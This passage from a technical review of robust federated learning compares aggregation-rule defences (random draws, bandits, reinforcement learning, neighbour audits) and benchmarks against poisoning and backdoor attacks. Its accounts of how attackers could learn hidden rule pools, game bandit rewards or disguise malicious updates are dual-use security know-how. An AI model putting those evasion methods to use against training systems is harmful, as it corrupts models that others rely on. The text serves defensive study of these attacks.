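However, the attacker was at a disadvantage against MixTailor because it only guessed one rule from the pool at random and chose the best scale against that rule. An attacker could instead try each of the four scales on all 64 rules and use the one that does the most damage on average. At MixTailor's average of about 5 milliseconds per aggregation, these 256 trials would take 1.3 seconds.

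Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues argue that a larger pool of rules makes attacks harder to compute. But the minimum effort they derive is only the sum of the efforts for the individual rules, so it grows roughly in proportion to the pool's size. They also know of no efficient method that is guaranteed to defeat several rules at once, though an attacker could use a method without that guarantee.

### Hiding the pool

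MixTailor lets the attacker know the pool. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues studied how much a server gains by hiding it as well. They allow any probabilities $p_i$, and prove that the draw withstands an attack if the rules that survive it have a large enough share of the probability:

$$\sum_{i\ \text{survives}} p_i \;>\; \frac{a}{a+b} .$$

Here $a$ is the strongest opposition between a defeated rule's result and the honest average, and $b$ is the weakest agreement among the surviving rules. If four rules are equally likely and the attack defeats one, the server picks a surviving rule with probability 3/4, so the condition holds if $a<3b$. If the attack defeats two of the four, $a$ must be smaller than $b$. When all rules are equally likely, the condition is essentially MixTailor's. A server can't check the condition during training, because $a$ and $b$ depend on the attack and on the honest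 average.

By the same theorem, the random draw's expected robustness coefficient is the average of the rules' coefficients. By that measure, the server would do better to always use its best rule. The draw helps only because an attacker must choose one attack before knowing which rule it will face. Zhao and colleagues also prove convergence, but their clients send momentum, so the limit on memoryless rules does not apply.

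Their argument for secrecy compares two attackers. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the coefficient of rule $j$ under attack $i$. An attacker who knows the pool can pick the attack with the highest average over the server's draw $P_d$. One who doesn't know it has to guess, according to some probabilities $P_a$, and

$$\mathbb E_{i\sim P_a}\,\mathbb E_{j\sim P_d}[\alpha_{ij}] \;\le\; \max_i\, \mathbb E_{j\sim P_d}[\alpha_{ij}] .$$

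Zhao and colleagues describe this as reducing the damage from the worst case to an expectation. The expected damage can't exceed the worst case, because an average can't exceed a maximum, but that doesn't show how large the reduction is. In the two-rule game, when the server picks each rule with equal probability, an informed attacker uses A and does 22.5 points of damage, while one who picks A or B with equal probability does 20. If the server instead picks rule 1 with probability 5/12, both attacks do 19.6 points of damage, so the server gains nothing by hiding the pool.

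### Testing the hidden pool

Zhao and colleagues trained models on FEMNIST handwriting and CIFAR-10 photographs with 200 clients. The server sampled 20% of them in each round. Between 2.5% and 10% of the clients were malicious, so an average round included one to four of these among the 40 sampled. The pool of aggregation rules contained Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

The experiments compared a fixed rule known to the attacker, a random draw from a known pool, and two ways of drawing at random from a hidden pool. The first gave each rule the same probability. For the second, the server computed a trusted update from its own clean data, ran all four rules, and gave each a probability proportional to the similarity between its result and the trusted update. Damage was measured as the accuracy lost compared with plain averaging under no attack.

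The fixed rules and the random draws did about equally well against untailored attacks, in which malicious clients sent random numbers, flipped labels or used ALIE. The damage stayed about the same as the share of malicious clients rose to 10%. Choosing the rule at random helped little because these attacks didn't target a particular rule. Even plain averaging was fairly robust to label flipping on FEMNIST, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the sampling of clients.

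Under tailored attacks, however, the hidden draw with equal odds lost less accuracy than either the fixed rules or the draw from a known pool, and the weighted draw lost even less. The malicious clients used the Fang attack and the tailored attack of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, each in versions computed for the four rules. The advantage persisted with 500 and 1,000 clients, and when the researchers varied how much the clients' data differed.

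Zhao and colleagues suggest that changing the rule interrupts the attack, so malicious updates don't build up from round to round. This explains why random choice can beat a fixed rule, but not why a hidden pool of rules beats a known one. A server that picks each rule with equal probability behaves the same way whether or not attackers know the pool. Secrecy can therefore help only by leading attackers to choose a less damaging attack. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how the attackers chose their attack when the pool was hidden, although the size of the benefit depends on that choice.

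### What an attacker can find out

The server has to keep both the pool of rules and its draw from that pool secret. The draw is easy to protect because the server makes it only after the updates arrive. The pool is harder to hide because employees know it, the software may be public, and an attacker can guess that it contains well-known rules such as the four in these tests.

Zhao and colleagues warn that attackers can identify a hidden fixed rule by trying different attacks and observing the effect. Attackers can identify a hidden pool of rules in a similar way, from the published models. Suppose four honest clients send 2, 4, 5 and 9 and a malicious one sends 2.1. As the earlier table showed, Krum returns 2.1, the trimmed mean 3.7 and the median 4. An attacker who sees the honest updates and knows the server's step size can work out which rule the server used from the change in the model.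 If the server draws from four rules with equal odds, it takes about eight rounds on average for all four to appear.

An attacker who can't see the honest updates has to estimate them, which takes longer and gives less certain results. Even an attacker who knows every rule in the pool can't tell which one the server will draw next. Against that attacker, the server still has MixTailor's protection, but not the extra benefit of keeping the pool secret.

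Some attackers don't need to identify the rules. According to *XFED*, attacks that use no knowledge of the aggregation rule aim to work across many rules, like attack C in the game. PoisonedFL, which Xie and colleagues designed to push the model in one direction throughout training, may be an example. On CIFAR-10 it raised the error rate by about 55 percentage points against each of Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean when the server used one rule at a time. If the same updates do this much damage against all three, choosing among them at random won't help.

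PoisonedFL might be less effective when the aggregation rule is drawn at random, because it adjusts the size of its updates to the defence and may have sent different updates against each rule. But it adjusts them by testing statistically whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over past rounds, and an attacker could use the same test to adapt to a whole pool of rules without knowing which rules it contains. Neither the MixTailor experiments nor those of Zhao and colleagues included PoisonedFL.

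### The cost of drawing a poor rule

A random draw sometimes selects a rule that the attack defeats. In 2019, Fang and colleagues tested attacks computed for one rule against other rules, and we can use their results to estimate the damage. For the last two rows of this table, we assume that error rates average across rounds.

| Error rate on handwritten digits | Attack computed for Krum | Attack computed for the trimmed mean | Worse of the two |
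|---|---|---|---|
| Always Krum | 70% | 14% | 70% |
| Always the trimmed mean | 15% | 25% | 25% |
| Always the median | 18% | 20% | 20% |
| All three, equal odds | 34.3% | 19.7% | 34.3% |
| Median 96.6%, Krum 3.4% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |

Choosing among the three rules with equal odds is much worse than always using the median, because Krum fails badly against the attack designed against it. Even the best possible odds improve on the median by only 0.2 percentage points. Random choice helps most when each rule is weak against a different attack and none is much weaker than the others.

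Zhao and colleagues got better results than this calculation suggests. Their secret random choice of rule beat each fixed rule in the pool, including Krum and the median. Their experiments had at most half the share of malicious clients, and honest training may have repaired much of the damage between successful attacks.

Random choice can also take more computing time. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues say MixTailor's robustness requires no extra computation, but they measured an average of 4.98 milliseconds per round, compared with 2.18 for Krum and 0.15 for the median. The average is high because Bulyan takes 6.7 milliseconds.

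### Trusted data in the weighted draw

Weighting the draw by similarity to the trusted update makes the server less likely to pick a poor rule. Suppose the results of four rules have similarities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.1 to that update. The server then has a 0.1/2.2, or 4.5%, chance of picking the worst rule, compared with 25% in an unweighted draw.

The weighted draw needs clean, representative data at the server, which raises the same difficulties as it does for DDaBA and FLTrust. The server also has to run every rule in every round.

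The tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the trusted data and how much from randomness. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the weighted draw with FLTrust, which uses the same kind of data but makes no random choices, or with a server that always takes the result closest to the trusted update. Such a server would never choose the worst rule in the example, but it would be easier to predict.

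### Moving-target defence without a server

In computer security, a moving-target defence keeps changing the parts of a system that an attacker could exploit. Several researchers have applied the idea to decentralised federated learning, which has no central server. Each participant, or node, trains a model, exchanges it with its neighbours and combines the models it receives. A node can therefore change its aggregation rule, its neighbours or both. *Voyager* (2023) changes only the connections between nodes.

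*Mitigating Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized Federated Learning through Moving Target Defense* (Ye, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Zurich, tested a defence that changes only the aggregation rule. Ten nodes with similar data trained for ten rounds, while 10%, 50% or 80% of them added noise to their models. In one version, honest nodes picked a new rule at random every round, and in the other, they did so only after detecting a malicious node, which they then excluded.

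Drawing a new rule every round worked better overall. It helped on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 when few nodes were malicious, but the benefit shrank as their share grew, and on MNIST neither version made much difference. Ye compared both versions against plain averaging, so the results don't show whether drawing a rule is better than always using the median. The thesis is also inconsistent about whether the pool includes plain averaging. If it does, a node that draws from four rules will use the unprotected average in about one round in four, and one very large malicious update could then ruin its model.

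*Leveraging MTD to Mitigate Poisoning Attacks in Decentralized FL with Non-IID Data* (Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2024) compares changing the aggregation rule with changing each node's neighbours. To choose neighbours, each node scores the models it receives by their similarity to its own model and by their loss on its own validation data. It needs both scores because similarity does little to distinguish malicious models from honest ones when the nodes' data differ. In one example with similar data, two honest models had a similarity of 0.75, while an honest and a malicious model had about 0.5. With differing data, the figures were 0.59 and 0.54. The node groups the scores with DBSCAN, the clustering method that EnCAgg also uses. It then drops neighbours with poor scores and connects to nodes with better ones.

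Feng and colleagues tested ten nodes with differing data, up to 70% of them malicious. Changing only the rule gave about the same results as a fixed rule, both when the malicious nodes flipped labels and when they added random noise. They tested this change by itself only in the version that waits for a node to detect an attack. Neither attack was tailored to a rule, so the result agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding for untailored attacks.

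Changing neighbours made a large difference. With 70% of the nodes flipping labels in a fully connected network, every fixed rule had an F1 score below 0.2. Nodes that could change neighbours reached more than 0.9 on MNIST, 0.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10. The improvement probably came more from scoring neighbours than from unpredictability, since the nodes chose their neighbours by measured quality and not at random.

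The CIFAR-10 score was higher than the 0.58 that plain averaging reached with no attack. Feng and colleagues attribute this to nodes connecting with others whose models resemble their own, which reduces the effect of differences in their data. In a larger test with 20 nodes, 30% of them malicious, the CIFAR-10 score was about 0.5, well below the result for ten nodes, though Feng and colleagues present it as evidence that the method scales. Part of the drop may come from each node having less data.

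The method was weaker against backdoors, which succeeded more often as the share of malicious nodes grew. Changing both the aggregation rule and the neighbours gave the lowest attack success rates in most of the networks tested, but didn't stop the attack. Backdoored models received scores close to those of honest models, so the scores gave little basis for dropping them.

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) uses devices' network traffic to predict which are malicious. An attacker who disguises only the model update would leave that traffic unchanged.

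## Learning which aggregation rule to use

A server could record how well each aggregation rule has worked and use the successful ones more often, instead of drawing rules at random. Researchers usually treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one, but every play on a poor machine costs money.

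One common solution, the upper confidence bound or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average reward $\bar r_a$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar r_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $t$ is the total number of plays and $n_a$ is how often the gambler has tried option $a$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a server has used the median 20 times with an average reward of 0.6 and Krum twice with an average of 0.4. The median scores 1.16 and Krum 2.16, so the server tries Krum again. If Krum keeps earning 0.4, its bonus shrinks and the server goes back to the median.

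Another solution, Thompson sampling, draws a random value for each option from the range of values plausible given its record, then picks the option with the highest draw. Options with short records have wide ranges, so it still picks them sometimes.

### Learning which clients to include

*Shielding Federated Learning* (Wan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses Thompson sampling to choose clients instead of aggregation rules. In its method, MAB-RFL, the server keeps two counts for each client $k$, both starting at 1: $B_k$ for updates it judged benign and $M_k$ for updates it judged malicious. Each round runs as follows.

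1. For each client, the server draws a probability from the distribution $\mathrm{Beta}(B_k, M_k)$, which has mean $B_k/(B_k+M_k)$, and includes the client with that probability.
2. It looks for groups of updates that point in nearly the same direction, and discards the largest group as colluders.
3. It computes a running average of each remaining client's updates, reduces these averages to their main directions of variation and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, it discards the smaller one.
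4. It adds 1 to $M_k$ for each discarded client and 1 to $B_k$ for each of the others, whose running averages it scales to equal length and combines.

A new client has an average chance of 50% of taking part. Ten benign verdicts raise this to 92%, and ten malicious ones lower it to 8%. The second step treats close agreement between updates as suspicious, because honest updates become almost perpendicular to one another after several rounds, even when clients have similar data.

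Selecting honest clients can produce a more accurate model than filtering out malicious updates, because it gives the server more useful updates to average. Wan and colleagues simulated 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, with ten taking part per round. The model was about 5% less accurate when the server picked ten clients at random and removed every malicious update than when it always picked ten honest clients.

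They then tested the full method with 50 clients whose data differed. The table shows results on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 48% of the clients malicious. DnC filters out the updates that stand out most along their main direction of variation.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | No attack | Label flipping | ALIE | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping | 76.6 | 40.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
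| Median | 75.1 | 46.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| DnC | 75.3 | 67.5 | 40.6 | 60.4 |
| MAB-RFL | 76.3 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 67.9 |

Wan and colleagues write that the attacks had no impact on MAB-RFL on CIFAR-10, but the tailored attack lowered its accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. They computed that attack against Krum and adapted it to MAB-RFL by having half of the malicious clients copy an honest update, so that the server might discard the copies and keep the harmful updates. An attack computed against the whole method could do more damage. The tests also don't separate the effect of the bandit from that of the two detectors.

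The bandit's only rewards are those detectors' verdicts. If the detectors repeatedly flag an honest client with unusual data, the server rarely includes it again and gets few chances to correct the mistake. If they miss a malicious client, the server includes it more and more often. The counts never fade, so a client that behaves well for 50 rounds and then turns malicious must be flagged 50 times before its chance of inclusion falls to one half.

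### FedStrategist

SARA applies the bandit idea to the aggregation rule. Hu, Zhang and Li (2025), in *Adapting Aggregation Rule for Robust Federated Learning under Dynamic Attacks*, describe a server that monitors training results and uses a UCB-based algorithm to adjust modules within its rule. They report that SARA kept training robust on two datasets and under two attack scenarios, with negligible extra computation. Later papers describe SARA slightly differently, as choosing among complete rules.

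An ordinary bandit chooses an aggregation rule by its past performance and ignores the current round's updates. Haque and colleagues compare it to a doctor who prescribes an antibiotic by its average success over the past year without looking at the patient's symptoms. Their FedStrategist is a contextual bandit, so it also takes the current round's updates into account.

1. The server takes three measurements of the current updates: the variance of their lengths, the average cosine similarity between pairs of updates, and the length of their average. Together these form a vector $x_t$.
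2. It scores each rule $a$ with a method called LinUCB:

$$\text{score}(a) = x_t^{\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x_t^{\top}A_a^{-1}x_t}.$$

3. It applies the rule with the highest score, choosing among plain averaging, the median and Krum.
4. It measures the new model's accuracy on a small validation set and computes the reward

$$R_t = (\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}) - \lambda\, C_a .$$

5. It uses this reward to update its estimates for the rule it chose.

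The first term of the score is the reward predicted from the measurements, using coefficients $\hat\theta_a$ learned from earlier rounds. The matrix $A_a$ summarises the conditions in which the server has used rule $a$ before, so the second term is large when the rule is untested in conditions like the current ones. Haque and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.5. In the reward, $C_a$ represents how much computation the rule needs, which they set at 0.1 for plain averaging, 0.4 for the median and 0.8 for Krum. The operator chooses $\lambda$.

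The tests used CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, five of them malicious. In the standard attack, the malicious clients made their updates about five times as long. In the disguised attack, they matched the length of their updates to the honest average to evade the first measurement. The table gives final accuracy with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Very uneven data, standard attack | Moderately uneven data, disguised attack | Nearly even data, standard attack |
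|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 20.2 | 39.4 | 43.3 |
| Median | 27.4 | 33.3 | 44.4 |
| Krum | 10.0 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| FedStrategist | 28.7 | 38.8 | 44.3 |

Haque and colleagues conclude that FedStrategist outperforms any single fixed rule across these scenarios, but it did so only in the first, where it beat the median by 1.3 percentage points. A lead that small could be due to chance, because the tables give the variation over the last ten rounds but not between repeated runs.

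The third scenario in the FedStrategist paper was designed to favour Krum, which the paper calls "the clear champion" among the fixed rules. But in the paper's table, Krum came last, more than 3 points behind plain averaging. The paper also says that FedStrategist learned to follow Krum, but FedStrategist's final accuracy was almost the same as the median's.

Under the disguised attack, plain averaging had the highest accuracy and FedStrategist came within a point of it. Haque and colleagues argue that the attack had secretly compromised the plain-averaging model, and that FedStrategist's slightly lower accuracy was the result of protecting the model's integrity. They report no measurement of hidden damage to support this.

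The attack may have been weak. Haque and colleagues describe the standard attack as stretching an honest update without reversing it. If the disguised attack starts from the same direction, the malicious clients send honest updates rescaled to average length, and a robust rule loses useful information without preventing any harm.

### What the risk setting does

Haque and colleagues present $\lambda$ as a dial for risk. They label 0.1 "risk-seeking" and 2.0 "highly risk-averse", and say that a higher setting makes the server use robust rules more often. The reward has the opposite effect. The median earns more than plain averaging only if

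$$\Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{median}} - \Delta\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{average}} \;>\; \lambda\,(0.4-0.1) = 0.3\,\lambda ,$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the gain in accuracy during the round. For Krum, the required advantage is $0.7\,\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore makes the robust rules less attractive, and an operator who turned it up for fear of an attack would push the server towards the one rule that offers no protection.

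In practice, changing $\lambda$ had almost no effect on which rule the server chose. Under the disguised attack, it chose plain averaging in 92% of rounds at $\lambda=0.1$ and in 94% at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. It chose the median in 4% of rounds at every setting, while Krum fell from 4% to 2%. The table is labelled "75 rounds", but 2% of 75 is one and a half rounds, so the percentages probably come from 50 rounds. In that case, raising $\lambda$ twentyfold changed the choice in a single round, from Krum to plain averaging.

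The scale of the costs may explain this. If the reward counts accuracy as a fraction of 1, then even at $\lambda=0.1$ the median must raise accuracy by 3 percentage points more than plain averaging does in one round to get the same reward. The model gained only about half a point per round on average, so the cost would have determined nearly every choice at all four settings.

These choices also undermine the claim that FedStrategist protected the model's integrity under the disguised attack. At $\lambda=0.5$, it used plain averaging in 94% of rounds, although Haque and colleagues consider that rule compromised. They credit the remaining measurements for FedStrategist's good result, but a server that ignored all three measurements and always averaged would have done slightly better.

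TARS, introduced in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Selection for Robust Federated Learning under Adaptive Adversaries* (Ahmed, Obaidat and colleagues, 2025), scores each client by its update's length, direction and loss on a validation set. The server then picks a rule using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that, unlike a bandit, also counts the rewards expected in later rounds. The reward combines the new model's accuracy and loss with the clients' average trust score. However, the server computes the trust scores before it picks a rule, so in any round this part of the reward is the same for every rule. It can influence the choice only through its effect on later rounds.

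Ahmed and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two of ten clients malicious, compared with 76.9% for SARA and 77.6% for FLTrust. They also say that some of their accuracy numbers may be "derived by careful synthesis of referenced figures" instead of coming from their own runs, so these figures are weak evidence.

### Learning weights from reconstructed data

A server can also learn how much weight to give each client, which offers finer control than choosing among three or four rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) builds adaptive weights into the optimisation problem that training solves. With AdaAggRL, from *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the server learns to weight clients based on signs of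 whether their data stay the same.

An honest client trains on the same data throughout, so its updates should always look as if they came from similar examples. A client that makes up its updates doesn't compute them from such data, so the server checks whether each client's updates are consistent in this way.

1. It starts with 16 random images and adjusts them for 30 steps so that their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the client's update. The result is a rough guess at the client's training data.
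2. An image-recognition network turns these images into lists of features.
3. The server compares the client's current features with its earlier ones, and compares both with the average over all clients. A fourth score records how well the reconstructed images reproduce the update.
4. A learned policy decides how much each of the four scores counts and where to set the cut-off. The server excludes clients whose combined score is below it.
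5. A counter for each client rises by 1 when the server excludes it and falls by 1, but never below zero, when the server accepts it. The server divides the client's weight by a penalty factor once for each point on the counter.

With a penalty factor of 2, a client that the server has just excluded three times in a row gets a quarter of its normal weight when the server next accepts it.

The policy comes from TD3, a reinforcement-learning method in which one neural network proposes an action and two others estimate its long-term reward. The reward is the fall in the shared model's loss. A server can't compute the loss on the clients' private data, so Wang and colleagues train the policy in a simulation of federated learning that includes malicious clients. How well the policy works in a real system therefore depends on how closely the simulated attackers resemble the real ones.

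The tests covered four attacks, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. Three were IPM, the Fang attack and explicit boosting, in which the attacker trains towards a chosen error and scales up the update. In the fourth, the attacker uses the shared models to build its own simulation of the system and trains an attack policy in it by reinforcement learning.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Explicit boosting | IPM | Fang attack | Learned attack |
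|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72.4 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 9.0 |
| Median | 44.8 | 73.1 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| Clipping, then median | 70.9 | 73.6 | 60.5 | 11.5 |
| FLTrust | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| AdaAggRL | 74.5 | 75.0 | 75.8 | 75.3 |

Against each of the first three attacks, at least one other defence came within 3 points of AdaAggRL's accuracy, but it was a different one each time. AdaAggRL's own accuracy varied by little more than a point across all four attacks. Its lead was largest against the learned attack, where it reached 95.6% on unevenly divided handwritten digits while every other defence reached 49% or less.

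Several results for the other defences under the learned attack are exact multiples of 1/32, such as 56.25% and 68.75%, which suggests that Wang and colleagues measured them on very few images. Even with only 32 images, the standard error would be at most 9 percentage points, far too small to explain most of the gaps.

The extra computation was moderate. A round on CIFAR-10 took 7.2 seconds, compared with 8.7 for Krum and 3.5 for the median.

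Reconstructing the data has a more serious drawback, because people use federated learning to hide their data from the server. Wang and colleagues adapted the reconstruction from other researchers' method for showing how easily updates leak private images. They limit it to 30 steps because the server needs only a rough picture, but a server with access to individual updates could run it longer.

None of the four attacks targets the stability signal. Wang and colleagues suggest such an attack for future work, where the attacker looks for the most damaging update that still makes its data look stable. The mimic attack might already come close to this, because a malicious client that copies the same honest client in every round also copies the signs of stable data, so the server would have no reason to exclude it.

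### Auditing neighbours for backdoors

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, use a bandit in decentralised training, without a central server. A few defence nodes audit their neighbours' models with private test inputs. They take three measurements of each model:

- how confidently it classifies meaningless inputs, since a backdoored model may strongly favour the attacker's chosen class;
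- how much its predictions change when noise disturbs its internal signals;
- whether a few of its neurons respond far more strongly than the rest.

For each measurement, the defence node computes a score $Z$, the neighbour's distance from the median neighbour divided by the median of all such distances. The reward is

$$r = e^{-(Z_1+Z_2+Z_3)} .$$

A defence node keeps a running average of each neighbour's rewards as a trust score. It chooses whom to audit using this score plus an upper confidence bound (UCB) bonus, in which old audits gradually count for less. A neighbour that hasn't been audited for a long time therefore becomes more likely to be audited again. Ordinary nodes do no auditing, but most of the weight they give to other nodes goes to neighbouring defence nodes.

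Pan and Tang tested this with 20 nodes, four of them defence nodes, against a backdoor attack that disguised its updates as honest ones. In a network with a few highly connected hubs, they placed the defence nodes in central positions and made 30% of the nodes malicious. The backdoor in a model that sorts sentences from medical abstracts then worked 59.4% of the time under plain averaging and 9.9% with auditing. When they placed the defence nodes at random, the backdoor worked 28.8% of the time.

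The bandit's choices contributed little to the improvement, because the defence nodes audited 90% of their neighbours in every round. Most of the improvement probably came from the audits and the placement of the defence nodes.

The reward formula also looks too harsh. Even if all the neighbours are honest, about half of them score at least 1 on each measurement, by the definition of the median. A neighbour that scores 1 on all three gets a reward of $e^{-3}\approx 0.05$, but a node accepts only neighbours with a trust score above 0.4. Taken literally, the formula would eventually exclude most honest neighbours. This problem may not have appeared in the tests because trust scores start at 0.5 and training lasted only 15 rounds.

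### Rewards that mislead the server

Pan and Tang's audits provide information about backdoors that an accuracy reward can't. In their tests on traffic signs, 10% of the nodes were malicious and every node had the same number of neighbours. Under plain averaging, clean accuracy was 84.5% and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. The trimmed mean gave 84.1% and 48%, and auditing gave 86.0% and 5%. Clean accuracy differed so little that a server rewarding accuracy alone would have little basis for choosing between the three, and one that also penalised computation, like FedStrategist, would probably settle on plain averaging.

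Accuracy is also a poor guide to slow attacks. Because training error can keep falling during the Fang attack, a bandit rewarded for each round's gain would credit whichever rule failed to stop the attack. Reinforcement learning can account for later losses, but it usually discounts them. If each round of delay reduces a reward's weight by 10%, a loss that appears 20 rounds later has only 12% of its original weight.

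A rule may even be rewarded for repairing damage that another rule allowed. Suppose accuracy falls from 40% to 25% under plain averaging, and the server then switches to Krum, which brings it back to 35%. Krum receives a reward of 10 points. Had the server used the median throughout, accuracy might have stayed at 40%, and the median would have received no reward. Standard bandit methods assume that the reward from one play doesn't depend on earlier plays, but in federated learning each round starts from the model that the previous round produced.

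The server also needs many rounds to learn which rule is better. If two rules' average gains differ by 0.3 percentage points per round and each round's gain varies randomly by about one point, the server needs to use each rule about 90 times before the difference reaches two standard errors. FedStrategist's training runs lasted 50 or 75 rounds in total. While it learns, the server has to keep trying rules that may be unsafe, and one round of plain averaging can ruin the model under a scaled-up attack.

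An attacker can exploit this slowness by behaving well at first. Suppose plain averaging has an average reward of 0.5 over 40 rounds without an attack, while the median has an average of 0.3. The attack then begins, and the reward for plain averaging falls to −1 per round. A server that compares simple averages of past rewards will take seven rounds of attack to rank the median higher. The attacker can then stop until plain averaging looks better again. Giving recent rewards more weight, as Pan and Tang do, shortens the delay but makes the estimates noisier.

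Attackers can also manipulate the measurements that guide a contextual bandit. The disguised attack in FedStrategist neutralised only one of the three measurements, and Haque and colleagues leave attacks on several at once to future work. If an attacker matched the honest updates' lengths and their typical similarity to one another, the round would look safe, and the server would choose the rule that had earned the most reward in safe rounds.

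Attackers can also combine methods. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe malicious clients that split into groups, with one group planting a backdoor while another lowers general accuracy or sends decoys. A server that picks one rule per round may then have no rule in its pool that handles every group. Yue and colleagues propose a hybrid defence that chooses adaptively among existing ones, and report that it improves average accuracy and avoids the worst failures. They also designed an attack called Trapsetter, which steers training towards a nearby model that performs badly. It did 5% to 15% more damage than other leading attacks and remained effective against their own hybrid defence.

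## What side-by-side tests of attacks and defences show

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose which attacks and rival defences to test it against. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and found that about 30% tested only on the MNIST digits, on which even weak defences look robust, and that 40% relied on simple attacks. Independent comparisons avoid some of this bias by running many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

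### Fifteen attacks and seventeen defences

FLPoison, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests each of 15 attacks against each of 17 defences. It runs each pair on two datasets, with either one or several local training steps per round and with either similar or differing data across clients, for a total of 2,040 combinations. A small network, LeNet-5, learns the MNIST digits, and a larger one, ResNet-18, learns the CIFAR-10 photographs. All clients take part in every round.

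Eight of the attacks write the malicious updates directly to cause general damage. The other seven, one form of label flipping and six backdoors, corrupt the training data, and sometimes also scale up the update, to cause an error the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues publish averages over attacks or over defences, but not the result for each attack against each defence.

The first table shows how much damage each general attack did on the digits, averaged over the defences. Clients trained for several steps per round, and four of the 20 were malicious.

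| Average accuracy on the digits (%) | Similar data | Differing data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.5 | 91.4 |
| Random weights | 65.0 | 76.9 |
| Sign flipping | 81.4 | 56.6 |
| ALIE | 53.1 | 56.8 |
| IPM | 71.2 | 45.0 |
| Fang | 76.0 | 54.3 |
| Min-Max | 91.4 | 35.2 |
| Min-Sum | 91.0 | 24.5 |
| Mimic | 96.9 | 90.8 |

Min-Max and Min-Sum were among the weakest attacks when clients had similar data and the strongest when the data differed. Both attacks are limited by the distances between honest updates, which grow as clients' data diverge. Random weights fell from the second most damaging attack when the data were similar to the second least damaging when they differed.

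The dataset matters as much. ALIE did the most harm on the digits when clients had similar data, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed at 74.9%, about the same as without an attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard formula for $z$, which makes the shift too small. With four malicious clients out of 20, the shift is only 0.16 standard deviations. But the formula gives the same value for the digits, so a shift that is harmless to one model can badly damage another.

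The second table compares defences on CIFAR-10 under the same conditions. The targeted attacks are the seven that aim at a chosen error.

| Results on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy under general attacks, similar data | Accuracy under general attacks, differing data | Success of targeted attacks, similar data | Success of targeted attacks, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 63.5 | 56.8 | 41.6 | 55.8 |
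| Trimmed mean | 64.1 | 64.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| Median | 71.7 | 71.0 | 51.6 | 59.2 |
| Krum | 73.7 | 57.5 | 7.9 | 10.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.6 | 71.5 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| DnC | 76.5 | 75.4 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Centred clipping | 67.3 | 64.1 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| FLTrust | 72.7 | 70.8 | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| FLAME | 75.3 | 68.0 | 21.4 | 20.3 |

When clients' data differed, the median and FLTrust were more than 13 points more accurate than Krum under general attacks, but targeted attacks succeeded against them at least four times as often as against Krum. Krum probably resisted targeted attacks better because it discards whole updates, including any backdoor they contain, while the median can take some of its parameters from a malicious client. DnC had the highest accuracy in both columns, but it let through twice as many targeted errors as Multi-Krum when clients' data differed.

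The ranking changed again on the digits. When the clients' data differed, FLTrust came first on both measures, with 90.8% accuracy and 13.8% attack success, while Multi-Krum had 47.0% accuracy and 54.6% attack success. FLTrust had an advantage because its server held clean data from the same distribution as the clients' data. Plain averaging reached 56.5% accuracy, beating Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean, which all stayed below 49%.

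An average over attacks can also hide a serious weakness, since a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. The library from González and colleagues reports the worst result instead. In one of their examples, with two malicious clients and ten honest ones whose data differed greatly, a trimmed mean with clipping and mixing performed well against Opt-ALIE but poorly against two other attacks.

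### Single-shot and multi-shot backdoors

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares defences against backdoors only, in a setting closer to a network of phones. In each round, the server samples 10 of 100 clients for CIFAR-10, or 30 of 3,550 for FEMNIST handwriting. The attacker controls 10% of all clients and starts the attack after the model has learned its task.

In a single-shot attack, the malicious clients take part in one round and scale up their updates, as in model replacement. In a multi-shot attack, they don't scale their updates but poison their training whenever the server selects them over a window of 300 rounds. Each training batch of 64 examples then contains 20 with the trigger.

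The trigger may be a fixed patch of pixels or a pattern that the attacker optimises against the current model, as in the A3FL and IBA attacks. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10. For multi-shot attacks, this is averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window. Robust learning rate (RLR) reverses the update to a parameter when too few clients agree on the update's direction.

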